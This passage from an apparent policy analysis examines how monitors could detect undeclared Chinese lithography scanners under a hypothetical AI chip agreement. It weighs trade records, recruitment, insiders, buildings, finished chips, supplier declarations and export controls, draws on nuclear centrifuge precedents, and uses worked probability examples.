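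| Components from ASML's EUV machines | Licensing and customs officials in the exporting country | Probably, unless a government noticed and kept quiet |

The Japanese parts for the immersion scanners are the clearest case of purchases that nobody was monitoring. Because of the gap in allied component rules that McGuire described, a Japanese manufacturer that shipped an ordinary component to Shanghai would have broken no rule and would have had nobody to inform. The builders weren't violating an agreement either, so even an official who fully understood the order would have had no reason to treat it as a warning sign.

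The EUV components are different because governments had restricted EUV technology for years, and people in the exporting countries were responsible for enforcing the restrictions. If those parts crossed a border after the restrictions began, enforcers missed them or misidentified them, or somebody noticed and said nothing in public. The use of intermediaries makes it more likely that the parts were missed. This part of the "security failure" charge is reasonable, though it rests on a few anonymous sources and on the assumption that the components came from real ASML EUV machines.

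Export controls may also have made purchases harder to see. American controls created a commercial reason to buy used parts. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that they had also "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

Both programs still needed foreign parts, and some of those parts clearly indicated lithography, so necessity and specificity held up fairly well. Visibility was the weak point. More watchers abroad can improve it only for purchases that cross a border, so watching alone may not make tripwires work.

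Suppose a project buys 15 foreign parts inside China and five from abroad. If each purchase from abroad has a 5% chance of setting off an alert and the others have none, the chance of at least one alert is 23%. It would be 64% if all 20 parts came from abroad. If a duty to report sales raised the chance for each purchase from abroad to 20%, the chance of at least one alert would rise from 23% to 67%. But if the builder found the last five parts inside China as well, it would drop to zero, however carefully foreign sellers and officials checked their sales. To detect purchases inside China, the other parties would need owners there to report every scanner they resell and every lens they remove, and the government collecting those reports might be the one hiding the machine.

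## Whether detection must shift to people, buildings and output

If a hidden project can find its parts inside China, monitors abroad have to look for something other than purchases. A scanner still needs skilled people to build it and a building to stand in, and there is no point in having one unless it eventually prints chips. The argument for watching these things instead has five steps:

1. A hidden project will be able to make the parts it needs at home.
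2. Monitoring foreign trade will then reveal little.
3. People, buildings and output give signs that localization does not remove.
4. Those signs come early enough to act on, and monitors can tell them from lawful work.
5. Monitors should therefore move their effort from trade to people, buildings and output.

The argument for shifting detection is strongest when applied to people who know about the project and weakest when applied to finished chips. Its opening steps also leave out the tools that Chinese part makers may still have to buy abroad.

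### Chinese lenses and foreign polishing machines

Chinese firms can already make some of the parts a scanner needs. SMEE says that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in the machines it sells for printing chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But a machine could meet that figure and still use a foreign projection lens, and Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, describes a machine with Zeiss lenses as the flagship of the Chinese effort. The claim that a project can make all its parts in China is therefore a forecast, and it is more doubtful for EUV than for immersion DUV.

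A lens made in China may still depend on imports. Making one requires very pure glass, a machine that can remove a few nanometres from a chosen spot, and a measuring instrument more accurate than the finished lens. If the lens maker buys any of these abroad, the procurement tripwire moves from the lens to those inputs. Little public evidence shows which of them Chinese firms still import.

An upstream tripwire would be weaker, because one polishing machine can work on many lenses. Suppose a lens maker buys two polishing machines and one measuring instrument abroad, and each purchase has a 5% chance of setting off an alert. The chance of at least one alert is 14%, compared with 51% for the two foreign lenses in the earlier example. An alert would also be weaker evidence of a hidden scanner, since the polishing machine might be for telescope mirrors or for scanners that China has declared.

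Upstream purchases are more useful for estimating how many lenses China could make. Suppose a projection lens has 25 elements and each spends three weeks on a polishing machine, for a total of 75 machine-weeks. Ten machines working 50 weeks a year could then polish six or seven lenses. If China declared four new scanners with domestic lenses, the machines could have polished two or three more, and inspectors could ask what they were doing for the rest of the year. The estimate would fail once Chinese firms could build their own polishing machines, as the Changchun institute CIOMP reportedly does already.

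Foreign measuring instruments may remain useful for detection longer if the manufacturer has to recalibrate them. An engineer who visits the workshop every year can see what is on the benches, which customs declarations don't show.

### What a lack of alerts means

Monitors who see no suspicious purchases learn something only if a hidden project would probably have made some. Suppose they initially put the chance of such a project at 10% and, for simplicity, that there are no false alarms. If a project would set off an alert 90% of the time, a year without alerts lowers their estimate to about 1%. If it would set one off only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 8%. The monitors would see the same empty record in both cases, so they could easily remain reassured after the switch to Chinese parts had made that record almost worthless.

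Monitoring trade can slow a project even if it never produces an alert, because a builder who avoids a foreign part for fear of being noticed has to wait for a Chinese one or accept a worse substitute. This is a reason to keep monitoring the parts most specific to lithography, even when monitors no longer expect to catch anyone, as long as doing so takes few resources.

### How secret centrifuge programs came to light

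Governments faced a similar change with the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Thousands of centrifuges working in stages can turn natural uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. For decades, governments tried to stop the spread of centrifuges largely by controlling exports of parts and watching who bought them.

Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could withhold. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the study covered 21 programs and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp calls the belief that most countries need imports to develop nuclear weapons "misguided".

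A chapter by Kemp in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* covers 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Fourteen of them developed a basic design suitable for making weapons without foreign assistance. Where the dates are known, getting a basic centrifuge ready for mass production took an average of 25 months. The British and American programs that began in 1960 each needed about 15 months and no more than 15 technical staff. The British team drove its first machines with hi-fi amplifiers and later hired milkmen to assemble them. These countries all succeeded, so the sample may make the job look easier than it was for countries that tried and gave up.

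Kemp also describes how outsiders learned of the programs:

| Program | How outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Russia told the United States after the Soviet collapse | 34 years from the opening of the first large plant |
| China | A human source gave a tip in the 1970s, which US analysts could not confirm | Doubt lasted almost two decades |
| Iraq | Iraq disclosed it to inspectors after the 1991 war | Missed until then |
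| Libya | US intelligence came disproportionately from its foreign purchases | About 16 years |
| Iran | Outsiders detected a program with black-market links | Within six years |

Libya and Iran both bought from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold stolen centrifuge designs and parts. Kemp concludes that buying from Khan exposed them, because intelligence services were already watching him. Programs without such a supplier were much harder to find. Kemp also warns that closing black markets may push future programs to make everything at home, where they are more likely to stay secret.

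The record strongly supports the claim that trade monitoring reveals little once a state can make its own parts. It gives much less support to the idea that watching people and buildings will fill the gap. American analysts routinely concluded that the Soviet Union had no centrifuges, even though it had whole plants full of them, had the staff to run them, and was the target of an intense intelligence effort.

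Other specialists give trade monitoring more credit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* holds that some of the materials and precision machine tools are unusual enough for monitors to track. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and concentrated on buying abroad. Kemp argues, by contrast, that several buyers already had their own programs and that Khan's designs may even have slowed them down. Both sides can agree that these states bought abroad and that the purchases helped outsiders detect their programs. For lithography, though, China's industrial base makes it more like the Soviet Union of 1957 than like Libya.

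### North Korea's home-made parts

In 2013 Kemp and Joshua Pollack, a security consultant in Washington, presented evidence that North Korea was learning to make centrifuge parts at home or already could. The Star Tribune lists vacuum pumps, magnetic bearings, the frequency inverters that control the motors, and maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for rotors. Pollack said, in remarks quoted by the Press Herald, that "we can't catch them in the act" if North Korea no longer imports such goods.

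According to the Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts*, North Korea imported large amounts of centrifuge parts in the early 2000s, but outsiders saw few imports afterwards. Pollack judged that the country knew how to make the parts itself by 2009 at the latest. The drop in visible imports was part of the evidence for home production, but it could equally have meant better smuggling or a stockpile, so Pollack and Kemp also looked for direct signs of manufacture. They found state media photographs of specialised lathes, and accounts of steelmaking consistent with making the alloy.

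Kemp told MIT News that the two researchers used propaganda, leaders' travel schedules and official awards to workers to pick a few factories out of thousands, then read the technical reports connected with those factories. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear weapons, recommended more work of this kind because watching foreign purchases seemed inadequate for North Korea.

The method is much better at showing what a country can make than where it is making it. In *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, Pollack could not say with confidence that the photographed machines made centrifuge rotors, because a metal cylinder beside one of them might have been part of a weapon. Kemp told MIT News that some of the findings indicated only laboratory work. A photograph of a polishing machine in Changchun would likewise leave doubt about whether the machine made lithography lenses. China has far more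 patents, scientific papers and prizes to study than North Korea, but they would mostly describe its lawful optics industry.

### Tips to nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have seldom found secret sites by themselves. Baker counts four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where the UN Security Council had given inspectors unusual powers after the Gulf War.

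This is good evidence that inspectors need outside help, but it is of little use for choosing which signals to watch. Intelligence agencies combine spies, satellites and trade records, and rarely publish what led them to a site. Inspectors received the tip about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it. The count also leaves out any sites that nobody found.

Kemp proposes addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict technology or change states' motives. An agreement on AI could try to change motives by guaranteeing China a supply of permitted chips, which would weaken the commercial case for a Chinese scanner. Kemp doubts that similar guarantees of reactor fuel would win over many states that want a path to a bomb. A government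 that wanted more AI chips than the agreement allowed would probably be just as hard to satisfy.

### Building a scanner takes more people

The main difference in the monitors' favour is the size of the workforce. Fifteen people working for 15 months put in about 19 person-years. Reuters reports that thousands of engineers, in companies and institutes across China, are involved in the country's effort to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. If only 1,000 of them worked on a scanner for six years, that would be 6,000 person-years, over 300 times as many.

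Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one in 1,000 chance each year of revealing it to somebody who passes it on. A centrifuge team like the British one would have about a 2% chance of a leak. Over six years, a scanner project would almost certainly leak if all 1,000 people knew the secret, but the chance would fall to 26% if only 50 knew the full story. Even that figure may be too high, because fear of punishment could make everyone less willing to talk.

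A chip project also has to run for longer than a bomb project. About 5,000 basic centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year, and the state can then switch them off. A scanner has to print wafers for years before its chips matter much to AI development, so there is more time for staff to talk and for outsiders to notice the building.

A scanner also leaves less distinctive traces than a uranium plant, which makes it easier to hide. Inspectors can collect a uranium plant's particles by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and the IAEA found unexplained ones at three sites in Iran. Traces of tin or photoresist from a scanner would be unremarkable in any electronics plant.

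### False names and isolated teams

The Shenzhen laboratory carefully hid its staff. According to Reuters, one veteran engineer from ASML received an identity card in a false name and recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. The project's managers told recruits that nobody outside could know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another and restricts phone access for the more sensitive work. Many team members sleep on site during the working week.

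These measures worked for a while, but Reuters eventually learned of the machine, mainly from people who knew about the project. No customs record or satellite image is known to have exposed it. That makes staff the best-supported of the alternative signals, but the publicly known leak came most of a year after the builders finished the machine.

Recruitment could have given a much earlier warning. China's drive to hire chip specialists abroad dates from 2019, and policy documents that Reuters reviewed set signing bonuses at 3 million yuan (about $420,000) or more. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen team would have found it nearly impossible to copy ASML's machines without former ASML engineers. If specialists in light sources, optics and stages all leave for China within a few years, the pattern is fairly specific to lithography, and the departures happen before the machine exists.

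But nobody was well placed to connect the departures. European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track former employees, and the company told Reuters that it cannot control where they work. The project favoured recent retirees, whose departure would surprise no one. China's declared scanner makers also want such engineers, so a move to Shanghai or Shenzhen does not prove that an engineer is working on a secret machine.

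Singling out Chinese-born engineers for surveillance would be unfair to the great majority who do nothing wrong, and would probably be counterproductive. Two Chinese nationals who work at ASML told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. People who receive such offers are among the best sources a monitor could have, and they are more likely to report an offer if their employer does not treat them as suspects.

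Tracking former ASML staff will lose its value, much as tracking foreign parts will. The roughly 100 graduates who take components apart in the Shenzhen project are learning from people who built the originals. If they spend five years there, they can lead the next project and train a new group without anyone leaving the Netherlands. Contrary to step 3 of the argument, localization therefore removes the recruitment signal too, although one of the new engineers could still reveal the project.

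### A lithography hall from the outside

A scanner needs a very clean room, a floor that hardly vibrates, steady cooling and a reliable power supply. ASML's high-NA EUV systems are also so large that they require new factories with higher ceilings, according to heise online. The factory would have to be built before the machine could run, so satellite images might in principle show the site years before it produced its first chip.

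Buildings that house hidden lithography machines are hard to identify because many others look similar. Plants that make display panels, batteries, medicines or satellites also have large cleanrooms with heavy air-handling equipment, and most chip factories are full of lawful tools. An EUV machine draws roughly a megawatt, which is hard to notice in a large fab's total power use. Even the oversized Shenzhen prototype fits on one factory floor. A project can also avoid construction by moving into an existing cleanroom.

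Screening buildings is more useful for following up a lead than for producing one. Suppose China has 2,000 large industrial cleanrooms and one hidden scanner. If a satellite screening method flags 5% of the innocent sites and has an 80% chance of flagging the right one, a flagged site has less than a 1% chance of holding the scanner. If an informant names a city with 40 cleanrooms, the method would flag about two innocent sites there, and the chance for each flagged site would rise to nearly 30%.

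A hidden scanner inside a declared fab would be even harder to detect, because outsiders already expect deliveries, guards and a large power supply there. Only inspectors who searched the building would have a good chance of finding it.

### Finished chips arrive late

Laboratories can take a chip apart layer by layer and photograph its circuits with an electron microscope. Repeated immersion exposures leave small alignment errors that differ from the marks of a single EUV exposure. An unexpected EUV pattern in a Chinese chip would therefore be strong evidence of an undeclared EUV machine.

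Evidence from finished chips would come late. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Those dates are three to five years after the builders finished the machine. The state could also keep the chips in its own data centres, where foreign laboratories could not buy them.

Taking chips apart would hardly help detect hidden immersion DUV scanners, because a chip from an undeclared scanner would look much like one from a declared scanner of the same type. Monitors could instead compare the number of chips in use with the number that the declared machines could have made, but the margin of error would be too wide. In the earlier example, one good machine supports about 650,000 AI chips a year if half the chips on each wafer work, and a crude hidden scanner adds about 65,000. If 55%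 of the chips worked instead of 50%, the declared machine alone could account for those extra 65,000 chips.

Once the chips are in use, their power consumption is another sign. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, 65,000 chips would draw almost 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. A state could spread them over many sites, or mix them with declared chips if inspectors didn't check serial numbers. By that stage, the hidden scanner would already have done most of what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

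### Comparing the signals

| Signal | When it can appear | How clearly it points to a hidden scanner | How a project can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign tools for lens makers | Years before a machine works | Weakly; it shows only the ability to make lenses | Buy them through a declared lens maker |
| Recruitment from ASML | Years before a machine works | Moderately, if several specialists move together | Hire retired staff, use aliases, train graduates |
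| Report from an insider | As soon as staff know what they are building | Very clearly, if true | Isolate teams, punish leaks |
| New building or power supply | Before or during assembly | Weakly | Use an existing cleanroom or a declared fab |
| Finished chips | Three to five years after the machine, on the Shenzhen timetable | Clearly for EUV if China has declared no EUV machine, weakly for immersion DUV | Keep the chips off the market |

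Step 4 of the argument requires signs that are both early and distinctive. Among the alternatives to trade, only an insider's report clearly meets both conditions, and monitors cannot count on receiving one. Recruitment nearly meets them for now. Monitors should therefore shift effort towards people first, and use satellites and chip analysis mainly to check what people report.

Giving up on trade monitoring would still be a mistake, because the signals are more useful together. If trade, staff and buildings each gave monitors an independent 30% chance of noticing a project, the chance of missing it altogether would be 34%. Good secrecy would raise that figure by making all three signals fail together more often, but a project would still have to hide its trade, staff and buildings at the same time. Baker finds that nuclear arms control also relies on overlapping methods, and compares the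 process to testing pooled samples for a disease, in which a cheap test narrows the field before an expensive one gives the result.

### Asking Chinese suppliers to declare what they make

All these signals are ways for outsiders to discover what China does not tell them. An agreement could instead require the makers of lenses, lasers and stages to declare their output. Localization would then help the monitors in one way, because a government that had promised to report on the supply chain would control more of it.

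The Additional Protocol, a nuclear inspection agreement that many countries have added to their basic one with the IAEA, offers a model. Governments adopted it after Iraq came close to a bomb by using secret facilities. As Baker explains, a state under the Protocol has to declare certain factories that handle no uranium, including those that make centrifuges. Inspectors can normally visit these factories with 24 hours' notice. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further and placed the areas where Iran made centrifuges under continuous monitoring.

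For scanners, inspectors could keep an account of projection lenses:

lenses missing = opening stock + made + imported − installed in registered scanners − exported − scrapped under inspection − still in store

If China began a year with 10 lenses in store, made 14 more and imported none, it would have 24 to account for. If 15 were installed, none exported, three scrapped and four still in store, two would be missing. The same account would work for lasers and wafer stages. It would also have to include the lenses inside existing scanners, or a project could remove one without the loss showing up.

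A state that lied in its declarations would have to make the lie agree with many other records. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. A lens maker's electricity bills, glass purchases and wage records could contradict a false output figure in the same way.

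Declarations would also make cheating easier to prove, because inspectors would only need to find one undeclared lens workshop, rather than a hidden scanner, to show that China had broken its promise to declare suppliers. A secret nuclear facility is highly suspicious because, as Baker points out, states seldom have peaceful reasons for one. A secret lens workshop would be less suspicious, since its owner might just be afraid of competitors or American sanctions.

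Sanctions could well be the biggest obstacle. A Chinese firm that declared it was making good immersion lenses would give Washington a reason to restrict its suppliers. China would probably insist that other governments not use the declarations for export controls, but it would have little reason to believe such a promise. Reciprocity might help, with Zeiss, Cymer and Gigaphoton filing the same declarations as their Chinese rivals. States with nuclear weapons accepted inspections of their own civil plants to ease other countries' fears of a commercial disadvantage.

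The Protocol's record is too short to show that the approach would catch a determined state. Baker knows of no major failure under it, but also knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapons program while applying it. Inspectors did find signs of undeclared activity there. A government willing to build an entire secret supply chain would declare none of it. Inspectors are also often slow to clear innocent states. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished assessing whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

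### Protecting people who report a hidden machine

That last possibility would make insiders important to detection again. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and can check many kinds of claim, including those about chip production. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA wide authority to interview people who work in a state's nuclear program.

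A whistleblower program for lithography would have to work for somebody like the Shenzhen engineers, with a false name, limited phone access and perhaps a family within the government's reach. Besides a reward, that person would need a way to contact the treaty body without going through an employer, and a safe country that would take the whole family. China would also have to accept that reporting a violation is not a crime, which would be difficult for a state that classifies such work under national security.

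Isolated workers may also not know they are doing anything wrong. An engineer who adjusts a wafer stage could reasonably assume that it is for one of China's declared machines. An agreement could address this by requiring every lithography workplace to display its register number, and by telling engineers throughout the industry to expect one. Even someone who had seen only one room would then have reason to suspect a hidden machine if the number were missing or false.

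Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, especially if they earned a reward, so the treaty body would need a way to check them. American analysts could not confirm the 1970s tip about China's centrifuges and kept reporting that there was no credible evidence of a plant, although China had been working on the technology since 1961. Inspectors with a right to visit at short notice could have checked the tip on site.

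## How long foreign purchases will stay informative

Workplace register numbers, supplier declarations and protected whistleblowers would all need an agreement that does not exist yet. Foreign purchases already leave some records, so it matters how many more years those records will be useful as a warning.

The procurement window is the period in which building an undeclared machine still requires foreign purchases that outsiders can see. It closes with the last such purchase, which may come well before Chinese firms can make the part. For each part,

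year of last purchase = year a good enough Chinese version appears − years of use in stock

Foreign purchases stay informative until the project places its last foreign order for any part whose sale somebody abroad can see. Suppose a project expects a good enough Chinese laser in 2030 and holds three years' stock of the foreign one, so it orders its last foreign laser in 2027. It expects Chinese measuring heads in 2029 and holds one year's stock, so it orders its last foreign heads in 2028. Its purchases then stop being informative in 2028. Projection lenses don't count if the project takes them from used scanners inside China, even if Chinese firms need until 2035 to match Zeiss.

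"Good enough" here means good enough for a hidden project, not for a commercial fab. Photoresist has such a short shelf life that stockpiling hardly changes the date of the last order.

### One prototype, a small fleet or mass production

Imports end first for a prototype and last for mass production. A team that wants a single prototype immersion scanner can get every part from a used one. A small fleet, say three to ten machines, needs several matching sets of parts and a steady supply of spares. Mass production, say 20 or more machines a year, needs every supplier to deliver in volume, so a lens maker that produces three good lenses a year cannot support it.

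Foreign purchases will stay informative longest for the mass production of scanners, where monitors need them least because other signals would probably reveal the project anyway. Even if every part were Chinese, a state could hardly hide mass production, because it would need thousands of workers and several fabs to house the machines.

EUV purchases also come at different times from DUV purchases. The builders of an EUV machine may order little abroad, since no foreign firm will sell them EUV mirrors, but a machine that prints chips needs fresh EUV resist every few months. Foreign purchases could therefore be almost uninformative during construction and become informative again when the machine starts work.

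### Forecasts and what they are about

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, lists the targets for chipmaking equipment that China published in September 2015. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) reports the newer EUV dates that people familiar with the Shenzhen project gave Reuters. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, adds a target set by Zhejiang province. Jo reports the doubts of Korean specialists, and McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet.

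| Who and when | What the date is for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese roadmap, 2015 | Chinese-made immersion DUV machines | Before 2025 |
| Chinese roadmap, 2015 | Chinese-made EUV machines | Before 2030 |
| Fouquet, December 2024 | Matching ASML's best machines, in McGuire's reading | 2034–2039 |
| Chinese government, reported December 2025 | Working chips from the Shenzhen EUV prototype | 2028 |
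| People close to the project, December 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Zhejiang province, January 2026 | Homegrown chips and equipment at 7 to 3 nanometres | 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Commercial-scale immersion DUV | Mid-2030s at the earliest |
| A TrendForce article, 2026 | High-volume DUV production | 2028–2031 |
| Langdao Silex, October 2026 | Mass production of its EUV light source | 2029–2031 |
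| Korean specialists, October 2026 | A viable Chinese EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |

Fouquet's estimate is now two years old, and it may never have been a forecast. McGuire told Congress that China would not match ASML's most advanced machines for 10 to 15 years, but the headline of the news report behind that statement says China's chip industry is 10 to 15 years behind. Those are different claims, because engineers who can take finished machines apart might close a ten-year gap in five years, or might never close it. In April 2025, Fouquet spoke of "many, many years" but gave no number.

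Chinese firms missed the 2015 roadmap's date for immersion machines by a year or two, if the small batches of 2026 count as domestic production. The roadmap also set a target for Chinese firms to supply half of China's 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020. Five years after that deadline, Yole Group put their share of the country's whole lithography market under 5%. China also had a separate target of 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2025 but reached about 30%, according to Shivakumar and colleagues.

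China came fairly close to meeting its roadmap's date for having an immersion machine but fell far short of its market share targets. One roadmap is weak evidence, but the pattern is bad for a procurement tripwire because a hidden project needs a machine and doesn't need market share.

### Why a competitive machine does not mean the end of imports

ASML makes the most competitive scanners in the world but could not build them without German optics. Similarly, a Chinese firm might sell a good machine in 2032 that still contains a Japanese sensor or a German encoder. Conversely, a state laboratory could build a slow, unreliable scanner entirely from Chinese parts years before any chipmaker would buy one.

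None of the dates in the table marks the end of imports. The Shenzhen team could meet the 2028 target while still using the Nikon and Canon components that its prototype reportedly contains. Langdao's timeline of three to five years is for mass production, and the company has not said when it will replace the tenth of its source that is still imported. The Korean specialists are talking about commercial chipmaking when they doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade.

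McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips. That limit may not apply to a hidden fab, which could use a Chinese scanner alongside American etching tools that a declared fab had bought lawfully. The estimate also doesn't account for the foreign parts inside Chinese tools.

A more useful forecast would give the year when a Chinese team could build three working immersion scanners without ordering anything new from abroad. That year probably comes well before most of the table's dates for commercially competitive machines.

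### Three years of parts in a storeroom

Suppose, for illustration, that a laser module is the last part a project buys abroad. Each machine needs one, and a good enough Chinese version arrives at the start of 2030. The project plans to build five machines a year, starting in 2027. If it has bought 15 modules by the start of 2027, it has enough for three years, so its foreign orders stop three years before the Chinese module exists.

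Growth would force the project to order again, for example if it went from five machines a year to 20 in 2028. So would wear, if each machine needed one replacement module in every year after its first. With a 5% chance that any order sets off an alert, the results are:

| Project | Orders in 2027 | Orders in 2028 | Orders in 2029 | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five machines a year, no spares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
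| Five machines a year, with spares | 0 | 0 | 15 | 54% |
| Growth to 20 a year, no spares | 0 | 10 | 20 | 79% |
| Growth to 20 a year, with spares | 0 | 15 | 45 | 95% |

The rise from five to 20 matches the reported production plan for Chinese immersion scanners in 2026 and 2027. Including spares is also realistic. The American Enterprise Institute writes that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often provides it on site in China. A hidden project could not invite ASML's engineers in, so it would have to do the work itself and find the parts.

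A project that planned for both growth and wear would need to stockpile 75 modules instead of 15. That is five-sixths of the number of lasers that came with the 90 immersion scanners China bought from ASML in 2024, and the two foreign laser makers would certainly notice purchases on that scale. But a project that needed only three machines, and ran them lightly, would never have to order again.

The starting date of an agreement matters as much as the size of the stock. If monitoring began in 2028, the project in the first row would have placed its last order the year before, so monitors would see none of its purchases.

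Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled heavily before. Allen's CSIS paper reports that the chief executives of ASML and of ASM, another toolmaker, told investors in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the tools and spare parts they had already bought. A delay in the rules helped them stockpile, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed on controls in January 2023, but the Dutch government did not extend its controls to more immersion machines until September 2024, and Chinese firms bought many of those machines in the meantime.

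China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen from over a third in 2024 to about a fifth. This could be because Chinese buyers are using stock they bought earlier, but strong demand from chipmakers elsewhere would also reduce China's share.

### Rough dates for the window

The closing dates below are judgements based on the forecasts, the scale of the project and the possible stock, and they could easily be wrong by several years.

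| Project | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | Already closed | Nearly closed |
| Three to ten machines | Between now and about 2030 | Between about 2030 and 2035 |
| 20 or more machines a year | Early to mid-2030s | After 2035 |

Foreign purchases no longer help detect a single immersion prototype, because a used ASML scanner inside China can supply every part it needs. The same is nearly true for EUV, because Chinese engineers reportedly already have a prototype. A second EUV prototype might need more used parts from ASML's EUV machines, which are much scarcer than DUV parts and would have to come from abroad.

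For a small immersion fleet, how long foreign purchases stay informative depends mainly on when Beijing RSLaser can make a laser with a narrow enough spectrum. If it already can, or if the project has stockpiled foreign lasers, little of that time is left. Purchases of the Japanese components in today's immersion machines could stay informative for longer, but nobody outside the program seems to know what those components are.

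The range for a small EUV fleet starts in 2030 because people close to the Shenzhen project think that is when it could make working chips. Regular orders for EUV resist would begin around then and end once a Chinese laboratory could make a few litres a month of an adequate resist. Five years seems a generous allowance for that. If a laboratory started early, its resist could be ready before the machine, and monitors might never see a regular order.

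### Do tighter controls make China replace parts sooner?

If export controls push Chinese firms to replace foreign parts, each new control could shorten the window it was supposed to protect. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that broad American controls, which allies have not matched, have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American tools. Chinese firms and suppliers in third countries gain customers as a result. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American firms that sell such tools, paid for the study.

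How much monitors can detect depends heavily on who supplies the replacement part. If a Chinese builder replaces an American part with a Chinese one, there is no longer a foreign purchase to detect. If it switches to a Japanese part, the foreign purchase remains, but monitors learn less from it because Japan has not required licences for most component sales to Chinese toolmakers.

In a CSIS article, Shivakumar and colleagues describe how controls could have this effect. For decades the Chinese government pressed firms to buy Chinese products, but they mostly preferred foreign ones because these were better. The fear of losing access to foreign products gave firms their own reason to try domestic suppliers. Chinese toolmakers then had paying customers, whose complaints helped them improve. Shivakumar and colleagues put Chinese tools' share of the home market at 10 to 15% before the controls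 tightened and 35% in 2025. The 35% figure comes from the Chinese industry association, and other estimates for 2025 are closer to 20%, so the rise was probably smaller.

Allen, writing for the same think tank with funding from the RAND Corporation, thinks there is no simple link between controls and Chinese progress. The main evidence is:

- China had a plan for self-sufficiency in chips in 2006 and dated targets for tools in 2015, long before the recent controls.
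- Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before October 2022, when Washington greatly expanded its controls, and somewhat more slowly afterwards.
- China came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells although the United States never restricted it.
- In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on removing American products, when no significant American controls applied to the company.

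The YMTC example also supports the other side. Allen explains that the company acted because it feared *future* controls, after Washington had cut off the telecommunications firm ZTE in 2018. That suggests the threat of controls can speed up replacement before any rule takes effect. Allen accepts that controls made Chinese firms more eager to replace foreign suppliers, but points out that the 2022 rules also took away American components and expert help that had made replacement easier.

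Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without controls, and most of these figures are for complete tools rather than scanner parts. In lithography, China set its 2030 target for EUV machines in 2015, and the Dutch government blocked sales of the machines to China in 2019. People close to the Shenzhen project now also give 2030 as the date for the first chips. If controls had greatly sped up or slowed down the work, the date should have moved, unless the extra motivation and the lost access cancelled out. The comparison is loose because a target is not a prediction, but it doesn't support the idea that controls brought Chinese EUV forward by many years.

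McGuire argues that the United States should block more component sales to China because chipmaking tools are unusually hard to copy. By McGuire's count, China's most advanced processor chips were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three in 2025. McGuire would use the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The rule would apply to sales to every Chinese toolmaker, blocking Japanese and European components as well as American ones. Allies with equivalent rules would be exempt.

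Ball would try diplomacy first and turn to the same rule if talks failed in the near term. Ball agrees with Reinsch and colleagues that unilateral US controls hurt American firms while their competitors take the business. All of them would like allies to join. If the allies refuse, Reinsch and colleagues would hold back from further unilateral controls, while Ball and McGuire would impose American rules on the allies' companies.

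A secret state laboratory will use a Chinese laser as soon as one works, whatever commercial fabs prefer. But that can happen sooner if those fabs have spent years paying RSLaser to improve its lasers.

### What a refusal does to the evidence

Earlier controls have already moved many sales out of American view. Allen's CSIS paper compares the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China with all American exports of such tools to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, so at most about a third of the 2024 sales could have shipped from the United States, where customs officers could record them. Industry sources also told CSIS that Chinese customers were requiring suppliers to remove American citizens from their supply chains, so fewer of the people who handle an order now have to answer to American law.

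Bans also hide buyers who expect to be refused, because those buyers don't apply. A ban may still produce very good evidence in its first months, because some buyers don't yet know the rules. After a few refusals, serious buyers turn to Chinese parts or to smugglers. They take a greater risk on each smuggled order, but they place fewer orders.

Suppose a project wants ten foreign laser parts. All the numbers here are invented:

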